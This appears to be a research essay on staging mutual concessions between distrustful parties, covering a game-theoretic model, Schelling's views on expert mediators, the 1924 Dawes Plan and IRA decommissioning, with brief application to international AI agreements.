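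Arvia and Belmark would face a similar trade-off if they made each step larger than the one before. Suppose the second step was twice the size of the first, the third three times, and so on up to the tenth. Arvia would give up only 0.18 in the first step, and would need just a 3.5% chance of a reliable partner to take it. But the last step would mean giving up 1.82, so the temptation to skip it would be nearly twice as large as with equal steps.

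The most natural remedy is a benefit that continues after the exchange and that a side would lose by cheating. In Hua and Watson's game, which has no fixed last period, a partner keeps cooperating if betrayal would gain it no more than all future cooperation is worth. If good relations after the tenth round are worth 0.2 a year to Belmark, and it values each year at 90% of the one before, they are worth 2 in total. That is more than the 1 it could save by keeping the last building shut, but far less than the 10 it could save by cheating in a single large exchange. Small steps still leave a temptation to cheat in the last round, but they make it small enough for modest incentives to outweigh.

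Schelling showed that taking the final steps simultaneously does not by itself solve the problem. Belmark and Arvia each save 1 by keeping their last building shut, whether or not the other opens one at the same moment. Simultaneous steps work if neither country can receive without giving, for instance if inspectors enter both buildings together and leave both at once when either country locks a door. They also work if neither country wants to cheat and each only fears being cheated. Fearon thinks two states in that position should have little trouble sorting it out by talking, though that assumes each knows what the other wants.

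The parties can also put down deposits. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggests that two people who don't trust each other may let a third person they both trust hold the stakes. If the holder always detects cheating, a deposit just over 1 is enough to make Belmark open its last building. If the holder detects it half the time, the deposit has to exceed 2. In the single large exchange, those figures would be 10 and 20, which a government is far less likely to hand over.

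### Mistaken accusations

Stopping at the first failure protects Arvia only if it can recognise one. Suppose both countries will open every building, and someone judges after each of the ten rounds whether they have complied. If each judgement has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a violation, and any finding of a violation ends the exchange, the chance of completing all ten rounds is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the chance of error is 1%, it is 90%. If the judge ruled separately on each of the twenty openings, these figures would fall to 12% and 82%.

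With a 10% false-alarm rate, two honest countries would get through six or seven rounds on average, and each would gain about 3.3 of the possible 5. Because honest partners gain less, Arvia would need nearly a 1-in-4 chance that its partner is reliable before opening its first building, up from 1 in 6. An unfinished exchange still has some value here, but false alarms would do much more damage in an agreement whose value depends on completion, such as one to eliminate an entire class of weapon.

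They also limit how finely the parties should divide the exchange, because every extra step means another judgement.

| Equal steps | Trust needed to start, with no false alarms | Chance that honest parties finish, 10% false alarms | Chance that honest parties finish, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 17% | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 2% | under 0.01% | 37% |

If the exchange were divided into a hundred steps, Arvia would need almost no trust to begin, but even a judge who was wrong in only one ruling out of a hundred would probably end the exchange before it finished.

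Requiring a second check before anyone acts on a finding can reduce false alarms. If each check has a 10% false-alarm rate and the errors are unrelated, both give a false alarm only 1% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises from 35% to 90%. But this also makes real cheating easier, because if each check catches 80% of violations, both together catch only 64%. Errors are also often related, since two inspectors who rely on the same ambiguous computer log may well make the same mistake.

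Deposits make mistaken findings more expensive. If a single finding is enough to forfeit a deposit, and the false-alarm rate is 10%, then the chance that an honest party loses a deposit at least once over ten judgements is about 65%. A careful government would hesitate to accept that risk. It might prefer a rule under which a first finding suspends the next step while the experts investigate, and a party loses its deposit only if they confirm the finding.

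The calculations assume that each judgement is independent and that the error rate stays constant, which would not be exactly true of any real inspection. They probably make the case without a committee look better than it would be, because rivals that judge each other have less access than an agreed inspector and more reason to assume the worst.

### What the experts can supply

What a committee could contribute is an inference from these writers' arguments, though Schelling's discussion of mediators comes close to describing one.

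A committee could begin by making an obvious proposal. Arvia and Belmark can arrange their twenty openings in 1,024 different ways even if neither may ever be more than one building ahead. Both would accept most of these, which makes it surprisingly hard to settle on one. Schelling uses the term "focal point" for an outcome that stands out enough that everyone expects everyone else to accept it, and he thinks a mediator can create one simply by suggesting it. He compares the mediator to a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority, but even the drivers who wait longest get home sooner if everybody obeys. Fact-finding reports can have the same effect, which Schelling attributes less to their facts than to the specific suggestion they provide.

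That gives a committee some power to favour one side. Schelling observes that an argument over how to share costs depends on whether the staff have prepared figures for national income or for the balance of payments. In AI the choice of measure could matter as much. A timetable measured in days of delay would follow Anthropic's approach, and one based on capability thresholds would follow OpenAI's. The measure used in the experts' first draft might be hard to change, so both sides should probably have a say in choosing it before the experts propose any numbers.

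Experts can also find smaller steps than the negotiators would, and can warn when a step would give the other side a decisive advantage. To make a step checkable, the parties may have to use a substitute for what they really care about. Schelling notes that when nobody can observe the thing itself, they may have to base the bargain on something observable and draw a somewhat arbitrary line between compliance and violation. For example, Arvia cares about dangerous research, but the agreement might have to cover deliveries of equipment instead.

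In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, starting with about a third of the stakes produced more cooperation when a player had chosen that division than when the experimenters had imposed it. The researchers don't claim to know why, but choosing a sensible division may show a partner that the player understands the game and intends to cooperate. If that holds for governments, a committee might do better to offer several workable schedules and let the parties choose between them in public than to prescribe one.

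A committee can make better judgements than the parties because it can see evidence that they would never show each other. Schelling mentions companies that give trade secrets to a statistical bureau, which publishes only totals and averages and destroys the individual figures. He also describes a mediator who compares two confidential offers and says only whether they are compatible. Rival developers might let a committee examine training records on similar terms. The committee's speed also matters because, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues, verifying AI agreements makes defection less attractive if it keeps a cheat from building a large lead.

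Finally, experts can give leaders political cover. Schelling writes that a negotiator who makes a concession needs an "excuse", because otherwise the other side will conclude that earlier firmness was a bluff and that more concessions will follow. Someone who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold there, but a retreat to 49% suggests further concessions. A mediator's suggestion can provide a similar stopping place. A leader who accepts the experts' timetable has conceded to the experts rather than the rival, and can say so at home. This works only while the experts seem independent, so a government that appoints its friends to the committee weakens its own cover.

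Experts cannot make a party want the deal, so they would have little to offer while President Trump rejects a slowdown outright. They also cannot stop a party from holding out for better terms, although a widely accepted proposal may make holding out more embarrassing.

A committee also has no means of its own to punish a cheat. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams may pledge to take safety precautions that cost them money and slow them down. Some teams make the pledge and then ignore it. The pledges lead to good outcomes if either a competitor that kept its word or an outside institution punishes those teams by slowing their development. A competitor that punishes them also loses some speed, which gives it a reason to leave the punishment to others.

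A committee could tell the competitors whom to punish, and a public finding might make a violation harder for them to ignore. It could impose a penalty itself only if the parties had given it the means beforehand. Schelling makes the same point about arbitrators, whose rulings bind only when the parties have deliberately put something of their own at risk. For Arvia and Belmark, this could be a deposit worth a little more than one building.

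## How did the Dawes Committee settle the order of payment and withdrawal in 1924?

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, after Germany repeatedly fell behind on reparations owed under the Treaty of Versailles. The German government called for passive resistance there and printed money to pay striking workers, which helped turn inflation into hyperinflation. France would not leave until reparations were secure, and Germany said it could not pay while foreign authorities controlled its most productive district. In April 1924 a committee of experts proposed terms that both governments later accepted, although its instructions did not mention the Ruhr.

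Besides disagreeing about who should move first, the two sides disputed a question of fact (how much Germany could afford) and one of substance (how much it ought to pay). In 1921 the Allies had set the debt at 132 billion gold marks, or about $33 billion. *Reparations revisited* (Yee, 2019) puts the realistic bill at 50 billion, because the other 82 billion was in bonds that would bear no interest until Germany had paid off the rest. Germany was to pay 2 billion a year plus 26% of the value of its exports, according to *The reparation problem, 1918-1924*. France also wanted security against a stronger neighbour, and Yee describes the occupation as partly a way of using economic means for political ends.

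France and Germany disagreed on what the last steps were, so taking every step at once would probably not have satisfied them. The committee's main achievement was to find a smaller exchange that both might accept, in which Germany paid for some years and got the Ruhr back.

### Ten experts, none of them German

The Reparation Commission, the Allied body that administered the debt, set up two committees on 30 November 1923. The first was to find ways to balance Germany's budget and stabilise its currency. The second was to estimate how much capital Germans had moved abroad and find ways to bring it back, according to *The Dawes Report on German Reparation Payments* (1924). Yee writes that the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, would not have accepted the first committee without the second, which the historian Stephen Schuker calls "little more than a sop to public opinion".

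The budget committee became known as the Dawes Committee after its chairman, Charles Dawes, a former director of the US budget. It had two members each from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Belgium. All five countries had a stake in the outcome, so the committee was hardly neutral in that sense. Four of them had claims on Germany, and the Allies owed the United States large war debts that they could repay more easily if Germany paid.

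The committee questioned German officials and representatives of labour, farming and industry, according to Dawes's covering letter, which the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1924) printed with the full report. The members spent two weeks in Berlin and the rest of their time in Paris. Dawes also wrote that no government had limited its members' independence. He was vouching for his own colleagues, but the French and Belgian members did sign a report that assumed their governments would give up economic control of the Ruhr.

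The United States had only an unofficial representative on the Reparation Commission, so Dawes and the committee's other American member, Owen Young of the Radio Corporation of America, did not commit the US government to anything. Yee reports that the State Department still wanted to keep Wall Street bankers off the committee for "visual reasons".

Both France and Germany had reasons to care what the Americans thought. France needed American credit, while the Germans saw the United States as a check on French claims and feared that if they rejected a plan with American backing, France would be free to stay in the Ruhr. Dawes had close ties with the French, and Young handled relations with the Germans. This probably did more for the committee's standing in Berlin than a single German member would have, since the others could have outvoted him.

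### A mandate that left out the debt

The experts used their narrow instructions to avoid the questions most likely to divide them. They declined to say how many annual payments Germany would have to make, because that would amount to fixing a new total debt. They also ruled that military occupation and political penalties were outside their instructions.

The committee said it could find no practical way to balance Germany's budget while Germany lacked full economic rights over part of its territory, the Ruhr, so it assumed that Germany would get those rights back. In the text that the Federal Reserve Board printed, foreign measures that hampered the German economy would end "so soon as Germany has put into execution the plan recommended", and would return only after a "flagrant failure" to meet the agreed conditions. Germany would thus act first, but it would only have to set the plan in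 motion, not pay off the debt, before the measures ended.

Soldiers could stay as long as they did not interfere with the economy. Yee's research in the papers of the committee's American advisers suggests that the committee was deliberately silent on withdrawal. The economists Edwin Kemmerer and Arthur Young thought the Ruhr crisis had to end before anyone could solve the reparations problem, but they knew the French would not accept an explicit call for withdrawal. They tried instead to make reparations secure enough to remove the justification for the occupation.

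### How the plan worked

The payments started low and rose for four years. The committee counted on railways and industry for much of the money because they could afford new debt after inflation had wiped out their old debts. The figures below are in millions of gold marks.

| Year | Foreign loan | Railway bonds | Industrial bonds | Transport tax | Budget and sale of railway shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
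| 1 | 800 | 200 | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| 2 | – | 595 | 125 | – | 500 | 1,220 |
| 3 | – | 550 | 250 | 290 | 110 | 1,200 |
| 4 | – | 660 | 300 | 290 | 500 | 1,750 |
| 5 | – | 660 | 300 | 290 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

In the third and fourth years, the total could rise or fall by up to 250 million, depending on the yield of certain German taxes.

Foreign investors would supply 80% of the first year's payment through a loan. The loan both gave a new central bank a reserve of gold and foreign currency and paid German suppliers for the coal and other goods that the Allies received as reparations. It was probably the most useful part of the plan for the question of who goes first, because the Allies would start receiving reparations before German taxpayers had to find much money, and the lenders took on much of the early risk.

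After the fifth year, Germany would pay more if it grew richer. The committee proposed an index that averaged the percentage growth in railway traffic, population, foreign trade, government spending, coal consumption, and consumption of goods such as tobacco and sugar. If the index rose by 10%, Germany would owe an extra 125 million a year at first, rising to 250 million from 1934–35. The experts wanted a formula that anyone could apply without reopening the negotiations.

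The central bank would be either a new institution or a reorganised Reichsbank. It would have a monopoly on issuing banknotes, with minor exceptions, and the government could borrow from it only within strict limits. Germans would manage the bank, but a board of seven Germans and seven foreigners would have broad powers over matters that affected the creditors. The board's decisions would need ten votes, or a simple majority that included both the German president and a foreign commissioner, so neither group could act alone.

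The committee also separated the question of how much the German government could raise in taxes from that of how much money could leave the country without causing the mark to fall, which earlier negotiators had often confused. Germany would meet its obligation by paying marks into the bank. An Agent General for Reparation Payments, who chaired a transfer committee, would then convert the marks into foreign currency only as fast as he could without weakening the mark. Unconverted money would build up in Germany, where the creditors could lend or invest it. If the balance reached 5 billion marks, Germany's payments would fall to the amount the transfer committee could send abroad.

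This removed the need to agree in advance on how much Germany could transfer, which the experts wrote only experience could show. It also meant that the creditors would have to wait for their money if the mark came under pressure, which protected Germany but made the plan's yield uncertain.

### The London timetable

The report gave the order of the steps but not their dates, which governments negotiated at a conference in London from 16 July to 16 August 1924. By then Édouard Herriot had replaced Poincaré. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From June 23 to July 23* (1924), Herriot and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had to meet in Paris a week before the conference to clear up serious misunderstandings between them.

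On 9 August the Reparation Commission and Germany each promised to carry out their parts of the plan. Neither risked much by signing, because a clause in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the Reparation Commission and the German Government* (1924) voided these promises if the governments failed to reach their own agreement at the conference. The governments signed that agreement on 30 August. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Series No. 36* (1924) gives the dates.

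| Date in 1924 | Steps by Germany and findings by the Commission | Steps by France and Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Commission announces that Germany's new laws are in force and the Agent General is at work; Germany pays 20 million gold marks | – |
| 10 September | – | Stop charging duties on the customs line between occupied and unoccupied Germany |
| 12 September | Germany pays another 20 million | Begin handing over the revenue they collect in occupied territory |
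| 22 September | Germany pays the rest of the month's instalment | Abolish the customs line and ease restrictions on movement |
| 7 October | Commission announces that the bank and railway company exist, trustees hold the bonds, and lenders have signed contracts for the loan | – |
| 22 October | – | Return mines and factories to their owners and economic administration to German officials |
| 7 December | – | Finish transferring the railways they operate |

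The Commission's announcements triggered the French and Belgian deadlines. The steps were small, since Germany paid every ten days and France and Belgium had to hand over their revenue only to the extent that Germany had paid. The Commission could bring the dates forward, or postpone them only as long as was strictly necessary to complete the steps. It also decided whether France and Belgium had finished their part.

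Germany therefore agreed to be judged by a Commission of its creditors. The governments made this easier to accept by adding an American citizen, who would vote whenever the Commission discussed the plan. They also changed how default was decided. Under the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Agreement, signed at London, August 30, 1924* (1924), any member of the Commission who took part in a divided vote on default could appeal within eight days to three independent arbitrators. An American presided over the arbitrators, and their decision was final.

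The Allies promised not to impose sanctions under the treaty's reparations clauses unless the Commission or the arbitrators had found the kind of serious default the experts described. Even then, the governments had to confer about what to do, taking into account the interests of those who had lent Germany money. This made it much harder for France to send in the army over a late coal shipment. Other arbitrators would settle disputes between Germany and the Commission over what the plan meant, and three independent experts would decide how to repair a technical defect in it if the two could not agree.

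This timetable did not cover troops. Herriot and two Belgian ministers promised in a letter of 16 August to leave the Ruhr within a year if Germany carried out the agreements in good faith, according to a report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Time's *INTERNATIONAL* describes the deadline as a concession to fierce German opposition. "Good faith" is a much vaguer condition than a list of laws and contracts, and it left France some discretion over withdrawal, the step that mattered most to German opinion.

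In practice, the two sides made their first moves at almost the same time. The French parliament approved the conference's work on 24 and 26 August, the Reichstag passed the necessary laws on 29 August, and France ordered its troops out of one part of the Ruhr as soon as the governments had signed. The last troops left in August 1925.

By then Germany had completed roughly the plan's first year, financed largely by foreign lenders. All the payments that would burden the German budget came after France had withdrawn from the Ruhr. France still had some security, because Germany had pledged revenue from customs and several taxes, and Allied troops remained in the Rhineland. According to Papers Past, Herriot told the French parliament that he had kept the evacuation of the Cologne area conditional on Germany meeting its treaty obligations, including disarmament.

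### Why both sides accepted

The new governments deserve only some of the credit. Poincaré was in office when the experts began work and when they reported, and Germany accepted the plan on 15 April, before the elections that brought Herriot to power. The change of government in Paris therefore cannot explain why France let experts into the dispute. It may well explain the terms agreed in London, although Yee notes that even Herriot tried at first to get something in return for withdrawing the troops.

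Exhaustion came earlier and affected both countries. German prices were more than doubling every month by the summer of 1923. The franc was also falling, and France had little support abroad. MacDonald reminded Herriot in August 1924 that Britain had never recognised the occupation as legal, according to Papers Past's *London Agreement*. Herriot defended the withdrawal by arguing that France would be completely alone if it stayed. These pressures made a settlement attractive, but they could have led to many different settlements, or to one side's collapse.

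American money gave both governments a more specific reason to accept this one. In March 1924 the bank J. P. Morgan lent France $100 million to defend the franc. Yee reports that Dawes and Young had met the bank's officials two days earlier, hoping that a loan would give France a financial incentive to support the stabilisation of Germany. The loan's formal conditions were tax reform and spending cuts, not withdrawal from the Ruhr. But France depended on foreign lenders and could hardly ignore their wish for a settlement.

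The lenders had even more influence over the German loan. The Commission could not make its October announcement until they had signed contracts, so they could in effect have stopped the timetable. They also had good reason to worry that another occupation would ruin their investment. The London agreements gave the loan priority over other claims on the revenues Germany pledged for it, and required the Allies to protect the lenders' security if they imposed sanctions. An international group of banks issued the loan in October at 7% interest, with J. P. Morgan providing half.

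Expertise also mattered, though it did not produce a single answer. Dawes wanted to stabilise the currency before the budget. Josiah Stamp, a British member, warned that tax receipts would take at least a year to recover. Kemmerer and another American adviser, Joseph Davis, pointed out that Austria had covered its deficits by borrowing, without needing to print money. The final plan addressed both problems together, using a new bank to stabilise the currency and temporary relief from reparations to ease the strain on the budget. Roland Boyden, the unofficial American representative on the Commission, thought that without economists, a committee of businessmen could not have written a report "worth cable charges across the Atlantic".

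The experts were probably necessary for this settlement, but they could not have produced it without the lenders. They made a technical contribution by distinguishing between raising money and transferring it. The loan was another, but only because somebody was willing to provide it. The committee also gave French leaders something like the excuse that Schelling thought negotiators need, since they could say they were carrying out an expert plan for collecting reparations. In discussing the Ruhr, Yee makes the related point that the committee would probably have had less effect if it had openly said what the British and American governments thought.

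### The end of reparations

The Dawes Plan had no end date. In 1929 another committee of experts, chaired by Owen Young and including Germans, tried to write a final settlement. The Young Plan set payments averaging about 2 billion marks a year until 1988. In parallel, France agreed to leave the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. German nationalists forced a referendum against the plan, but the vote failed because only about 15% of voters took part.

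Then the Depression cut off foreign lending. In June 1931 President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year suspension of reparations and war debts. That August a committee of bankers under Albert Wiggin of Chase National Bank warned that Germany could not regain long-term credit until governments put its foreign payments on a safer footing. In December a committee under the Italian economist Alberto Beneduce found that Germany would be justified in postponing part of the next year's payments, and urged governments to adjust all their war debts. At Lausanne in July 1932 the creditors agreed to end reparations in return for a final payment of 3 billion marks, which Germany never made.

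Yee cites estimates that Germany paid between 20.6 and 22.9 billion gold marks in all, about a sixth of the debt that the Allies had set in 1921 and less than half of the more realistic figure of 50 billion. The series of expert plans largely failed to collect reparations, but the Dawes Plan did end the deadlock over the Ruhr. Germany made the first year's payment, France and Belgium left, and neither side had to trust the other with everything at once.

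Some of the later trouble came from features that made the 1924 agreement possible. Because the transfer committee would hold back reparations if the mark was in danger, private lenders could expect to get their money out of Germany before the Allies did. This made lending to Germany look safe, and Germany covered most of its reparation transfers with borrowed money. The experts had warned that borrowing could "disguise the position" but could not change Germany's need to earn enough abroad to pay.

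Leaving out the total debt also had a drawback. Ernest Patterson, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted in 1924 that Germany's bargaining power would grow as it recovered and that it would demand easier terms. This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, since the settlement strengthened the party that would later want to change it. No order of small steps could have removed that problem, and the Depression would have strained almost any schedule. The committee hoped its plan, which it had never presented as final, would make a comprehensive agreement easier once circumstances allowed, but the governments did not begin serious work on one until 1929, the year the American stock market crashed.

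## How was the disarmament deadlock in Northern Ireland broken?

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) called a ceasefire on 31 August 1994, after about twenty-five years of violence aimed at ending British rule in Northern Ireland. Sinn Féin, the political party allied with it, expected to join talks on a settlement. But in March 1995 Patrick Mayhew, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, required the IRA to accept disarmament in principle, agree to a timetable for it, and give up some weapons before the talks. The IRA refused to give up any until there was a settlement. It finished disarming in September 2005.

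Unionists want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. According to Hauswedell and Brown, in *Burying the Hatchet*, they and the British government saw the IRA giving up weapons in advance as the most concrete assurance that it had turned away from violence. Republicans, who want a united Ireland, suspected the prime minister, John Major, of adding this condition to please the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), whose votes he needed in Parliament. Leahy (2025), in *The Rocky Road to Decommissioning*, concludes from British and Irish archives that this was one of Major's two main reasons. The other was that Major saw his government as a neutral facilitator, though republicans never believed it was neutral.

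The weapons mattered less than the argument implies, because the IRA could make its own explosives and buy more guns. Its main loss from disarming first would have been status. Danny Morrison, a former publicity director of Sinn Féin, told Leahy that republicans saw the demand as an attempt to humiliate people who did not think they had lost. Smaller steps would not have removed the humiliation, since handing over even one rifle on British orders would have looked like surrender. Some republicans also wanted to keep weapons for defence because they remembered 1969, when loyalists (militant unionists) burned Catholics out of their homes in Belfast.

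### The Mitchell report

In November 1995 the British and Irish governments asked three outsiders how the paramilitaries could disarm fully and verifiably, and whether they were really willing to. George Mitchell, a former US senator, led the group, which also included John de Chastelain, a Canadian general, and Harri Holkeri, a former prime minister of Finland.

Mitchell's group, the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), reported within eight weeks. Everyone it met accepted the need for disarmament and disagreed only about timing and context, so the dispute was largely over order. The group also found that the paramilitaries would not give up any weapons before talks, which was awkward for the British government. Many of the people who told the group this wanted the paramilitaries to disarm first but did not believe they would. After that, anyone who insisted on disarmament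 first was in effect choosing to have no talks with Sinn Féin.

The group's central proposal was that the parties consider some disarmament during the talks, instead of before or after them. As the talks made progress, even modest steps on weapons might build enough trust for further ones. To reassure unionists in the meantime, parties would have to commit to six principles before joining the talks. These included using only peaceful means, accepting total disarmament to the satisfaction of an independent commission, and abiding by any agreement reached in the talks.

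The report also dealt with the fear of humiliation. Mitchell's group wrote that the process "should suggest neither victory nor defeat" and should not require anyone to be seen to surrender. Paramilitaries could destroy their own weapons as long as the commission verified it. They would not be prosecuted for possessing those weapons, and nobody could test the weapons for forensic evidence.

But the group left the timing and sequencing to the parties, and it accepted the governments' view that its remit covered only paramilitary weapons. Sinn Féin had told it that IRA disarmament was part of a wider demilitarisation that had to include the British army. The group replied that there was "no equivalence" between the two sets of weapons, and only welcomed the governments' promise to scale back security as the threat fell. The Dawes Committee had found a way around a similarly narrow mandate,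 but Mitchell's group made no British step a condition of its proposal.

Major responded by calling for an election in Northern Ireland before talks. While British ministers were preparing their response, The Independent reported that they favoured an election because it would test Sinn Féin's support and increase the pressure on the IRA. Near the end of its report, Mitchell's group had said that an election could build confidence if it were broadly acceptable. Republicans accused Major of discarding the rest of the report. Fergus Finlay, an adviser in the Irish government, also thought Major had ignored almost all of it.

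On 9 February 1996, eighteen days after the report's date, the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands that killed two people. Major's response was probably not the only cause. Some IRA leaders had opposed the ceasefire from the start, and Jonathan Powell, later chief of staff to Tony Blair, thought that after eighteen months of waiting, republicans had convinced themselves the British needed a shock.

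A British election broke the deadlock. In May 1997, Blair's Labour Party won a large majority and did not need unionist votes. Blair offered Sinn Féin quick entry to the talks, with disarmament to proceed alongside them. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July, and Sinn Féin accepted the six principles and joined the talks in September. The talks produced the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998, before the IRA had given up any weapons.

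So the IRA never carried out the report's main proposal. In practice it got the order it had always wanted, a settlement before disarmament. The proposal was still useful, because it gave Blair a respectable position between the two demands and let him drop Major's condition without openly accepting the IRA's.

### What counted as disarmed

The Good Friday Agreement provided for a power-sharing government of unionists and nationalists. It also committed the parties to use any influence they had to achieve disarmament within two years of referendums held that May, but "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement" (quoted in Melaugh, 2010, *Irish Peace Process*). Unionists could point to the deadline, while republicans could point to the wider settlement, which for them included police reform and the departure of British troops. The Agreement did not specify the order of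 these steps.

The governments had already created the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) in September 1997, as Mitchell's group had recommended. De Chastelain led it, and the other members were Tauno Nieminen, a Finnish brigadier, and an American diplomat, first Donald Johnson and later Andrew Sens. Its job was to consult the parties, propose methods, verify disarmament and report to the governments, but it could not order anyone to disarm.

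The IICD's *Initial Report* described how the commissioners expected an act of disarmament to work. A paramilitary group would send an authorised representative to agree on the weapons, the method and the place. At least one commissioner or staff member would attend. Before anyone destroyed the weapons, they would record the type and make of each weapon, the quantity of ammunition and explosives, the group's name, and the date and location. Nobody the commissioners consulted expected the groups simply to hand over their weapons.

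Mitchell's group had recommended complete destruction of the weapons. The Northern Ireland Information Service's *Decommissioning Scheme* (2001) required only that they be made "permanently inaccessible or permanently unusable". This suited the IRA, which talked about putting its arms "beyond use" and never about surrendering them. The commissioners could certify the result without requiring the IRA to call it surrender, the word its opponents wanted to hear.

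The treaty text published by the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs (2000) barred people working for the commission from disclosing what they learned without the commission's authorisation. The Irish Times' *'Confidentiality' is not mentioned in legislation that set up arms body* traces the stricter secrecy to a confidential scheme that de Chastelain agreed with the IRA in August 2001. De Chastelain later said that the governments' own scheme let paramilitaries request confidentiality. Either way, the IRA had a large say in what the certificate of its own disarmament would contain, but the unionists, who were supposed to act on the certificate, apparently did not.

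### Ten weeks of government

By the autumn of 1999 the parties had still not formed the power-sharing government. The UUP, led by David Trimble, would not sit in it with Sinn Féin until the IRA began to disarm, although the Agreement did not require this. Mitchell came back to review the problem and helped the parties find a smaller first step. On 17 November the IRA said it would appoint a representative to talk to the commission once the institutions were in place. Ten days later the UUP's ruling council voted by 480 to 349 to enter government. Power passed to Belfast on 2 December, and the IRA announced the same day that it had appointed a representative.

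The two steps were simultaneous but very unequal, since the UUP had joined a government while the IRA had only named a contact. To compensate, the UUP set its own deadline. It would review progress in February, and Trimble had prepared a resignation letter in case the IRA had not begun to disarm by then. The IRA condemned the letter in its New Year statement.

In the *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (1999), the commissioners expected disarmament but wrote that nobody could impose it. They were prepared "if necessary" to say when it had to start, though they preferred to agree a timetable with the paramilitaries. The Ulster Freedom Fighters, a loyalist group, told them it would consider disarming only after the IRA had begun.

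On 31 January 2000 de Chastelain reported that the commission was still waiting for further evidence. The British government published the report on 11 February, the day that Northern Ireland Secretary Peter Mandelson suspended the power-sharing government after ten weeks. De Chastelain's finding worked much like a trigger for the suspension, but the parties had never agreed to treat it as one, so republicans saw the suspension as a British decision in the UUP's favour.

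### Inspections before destruction

In a May 2000 statement reported by BBC News, the IRA offered a different step, letting outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps and return regularly to check that it had not used the weapons. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a former secretary-general of the African National Congress. The IRA also promised to begin a process that would put its arms beyond use. Power-sharing resumed on 30 May.

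Hauswedell and Brown describe the inspections as an innovative way to start disarming without much loss of face. The inspectors used a "two-key" system, which presumably meant that the IRA could not get at the weapons unnoticed. The IRA kept all the weapons, so the step was reversible, but each visit still gave unionists some evidence that the guns were not being used. CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, a list in an Ulster University archive, records three inspection reports between June 2000 and May 2001.

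Republicans now expected the British army to start dismantling its watchtowers in South Armagh, an IRA stronghold near the border. The commanders refused while breakaway republican groups remained active. Jonathan Powell pressed for faster withdrawal and complained that Blair would not overrule the commanders. In late December 2000 the government finally produced a withdrawal plan, but it required the IRA to give up some weapons first. This restored the original deadlock, in which the same condition had applied to talks.

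The IRA resumed contact with the commission on 8 March 2001 and met it eight times over the next five months, according to its statement in The Irish Times' *Key statements*. Trimble resigned as head of the power-sharing government on 1 July. The British and Irish governments then held talks with the parties at Weston Park in England and published a package on 1 August. In it, the governments named watchtowers and bases that the army would demolish if the threat fell significantly, and recommitted to police reform. On 6 August de Chastelain announced that the IRA had agreed to a method of disarmament.

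The UUP thought this was not enough, and the IRA withdrew the offer on 14 August. The IRA returned to the commission after the 11 September attacks on the United States, and on 23 October it announced that it had begun to disarm. The IICD reported that its members had witnessed a "significant" event involving arms, ammunition and explosives, but gave no quantities. This persuaded Trimble to return to government, at least for a while.

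### The failed sequence of October 2003

The IRA carried out a second act of disarmament in April 2002. By October the power-sharing government had collapsed again and the IRA had broken off contact with the commission. A year later the parties tried to restore the government through a series of steps on a single day, 21 October 2003.

Under the agreed sequence, Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, would speak first, and the IRA would endorse his speech. De Chastelain would then report on a major act of disarmament, and Trimble would follow with statements about restoring the government. Trimble (2003) explained this sequence in *Statement on decommissioning* the afternoon it was tried. Adams spoke as agreed, and his speech encouraged Trimble. The IRA disposed of weapons, but de Chastelain arrived late and tired at a press conference and could say very little about the weapons.

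The IICD's *Statement by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2003) lists "light, medium and heavy" ordnance, including automatic weapons and explosives. De Chastelain added that the quantity was considerably larger than in the previous act. When asked where the decommissioning had happened, he would say only that it was on the island of Ireland, according to BBC News' *IRA decommissioning report* (2003). He had examined every weapon and inventoried the explosives, so he had more detail than he made public.

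Trimble accepted that the IRA might well have given up a substantial quantity of arms, but said he probably had less confidence than an hour earlier. He put the sequence on hold. He blamed the republicans for demanding confidentiality and the commission for failing to build confidence.

Trimble and the republicans had agreed beforehand on "greater transparency", but neither seems to have established what de Chastelain would be free to say. He had little time to negotiate this, because the IRA reopened formal discussions with the commission only on the day of the act. He also feared that disclosing more would stop the IRA from going through with further acts. He was probably right to worry, but he lost the unionists' trust by keeping the IRA's.

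A similarly vague report had been enough in 2001, perhaps because any disarmament was news then, whereas by the third act unionists wanted to know how many weapons remained. Trimble also faced an election in November, so even an accurate report was of little use to him if he could not explain it to voters. Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) overtook the UUP in that election.

### Photographs and clergymen

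The next attempt failed in 2004, when unionists wanted photographs of the weapons' disposal. The IRA rejected visual proof as humiliating, according to the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database. Photographs could have given sceptical voters evidence that de Chastelain's verbal descriptions could not. They would also have been easy to present as pictures of surrender, an impression the IRA had been trying to avoid since 1994.

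In July 2005 the IRA formally ended its armed campaign and ordered its units to dump their arms. On 26 September de Chastelain announced that the IRA had disposed of all its arms. This time there were two outside witnesses, Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest. Good and Reid (2005), in *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid*, stated that they had watched the process minute by minute for many days and that the IRA had not appointed them. Both were known in Northern Ireland, and they came from different religious communities, so they could vouch for the three foreign commissioners even though they had no technical expertise to add.

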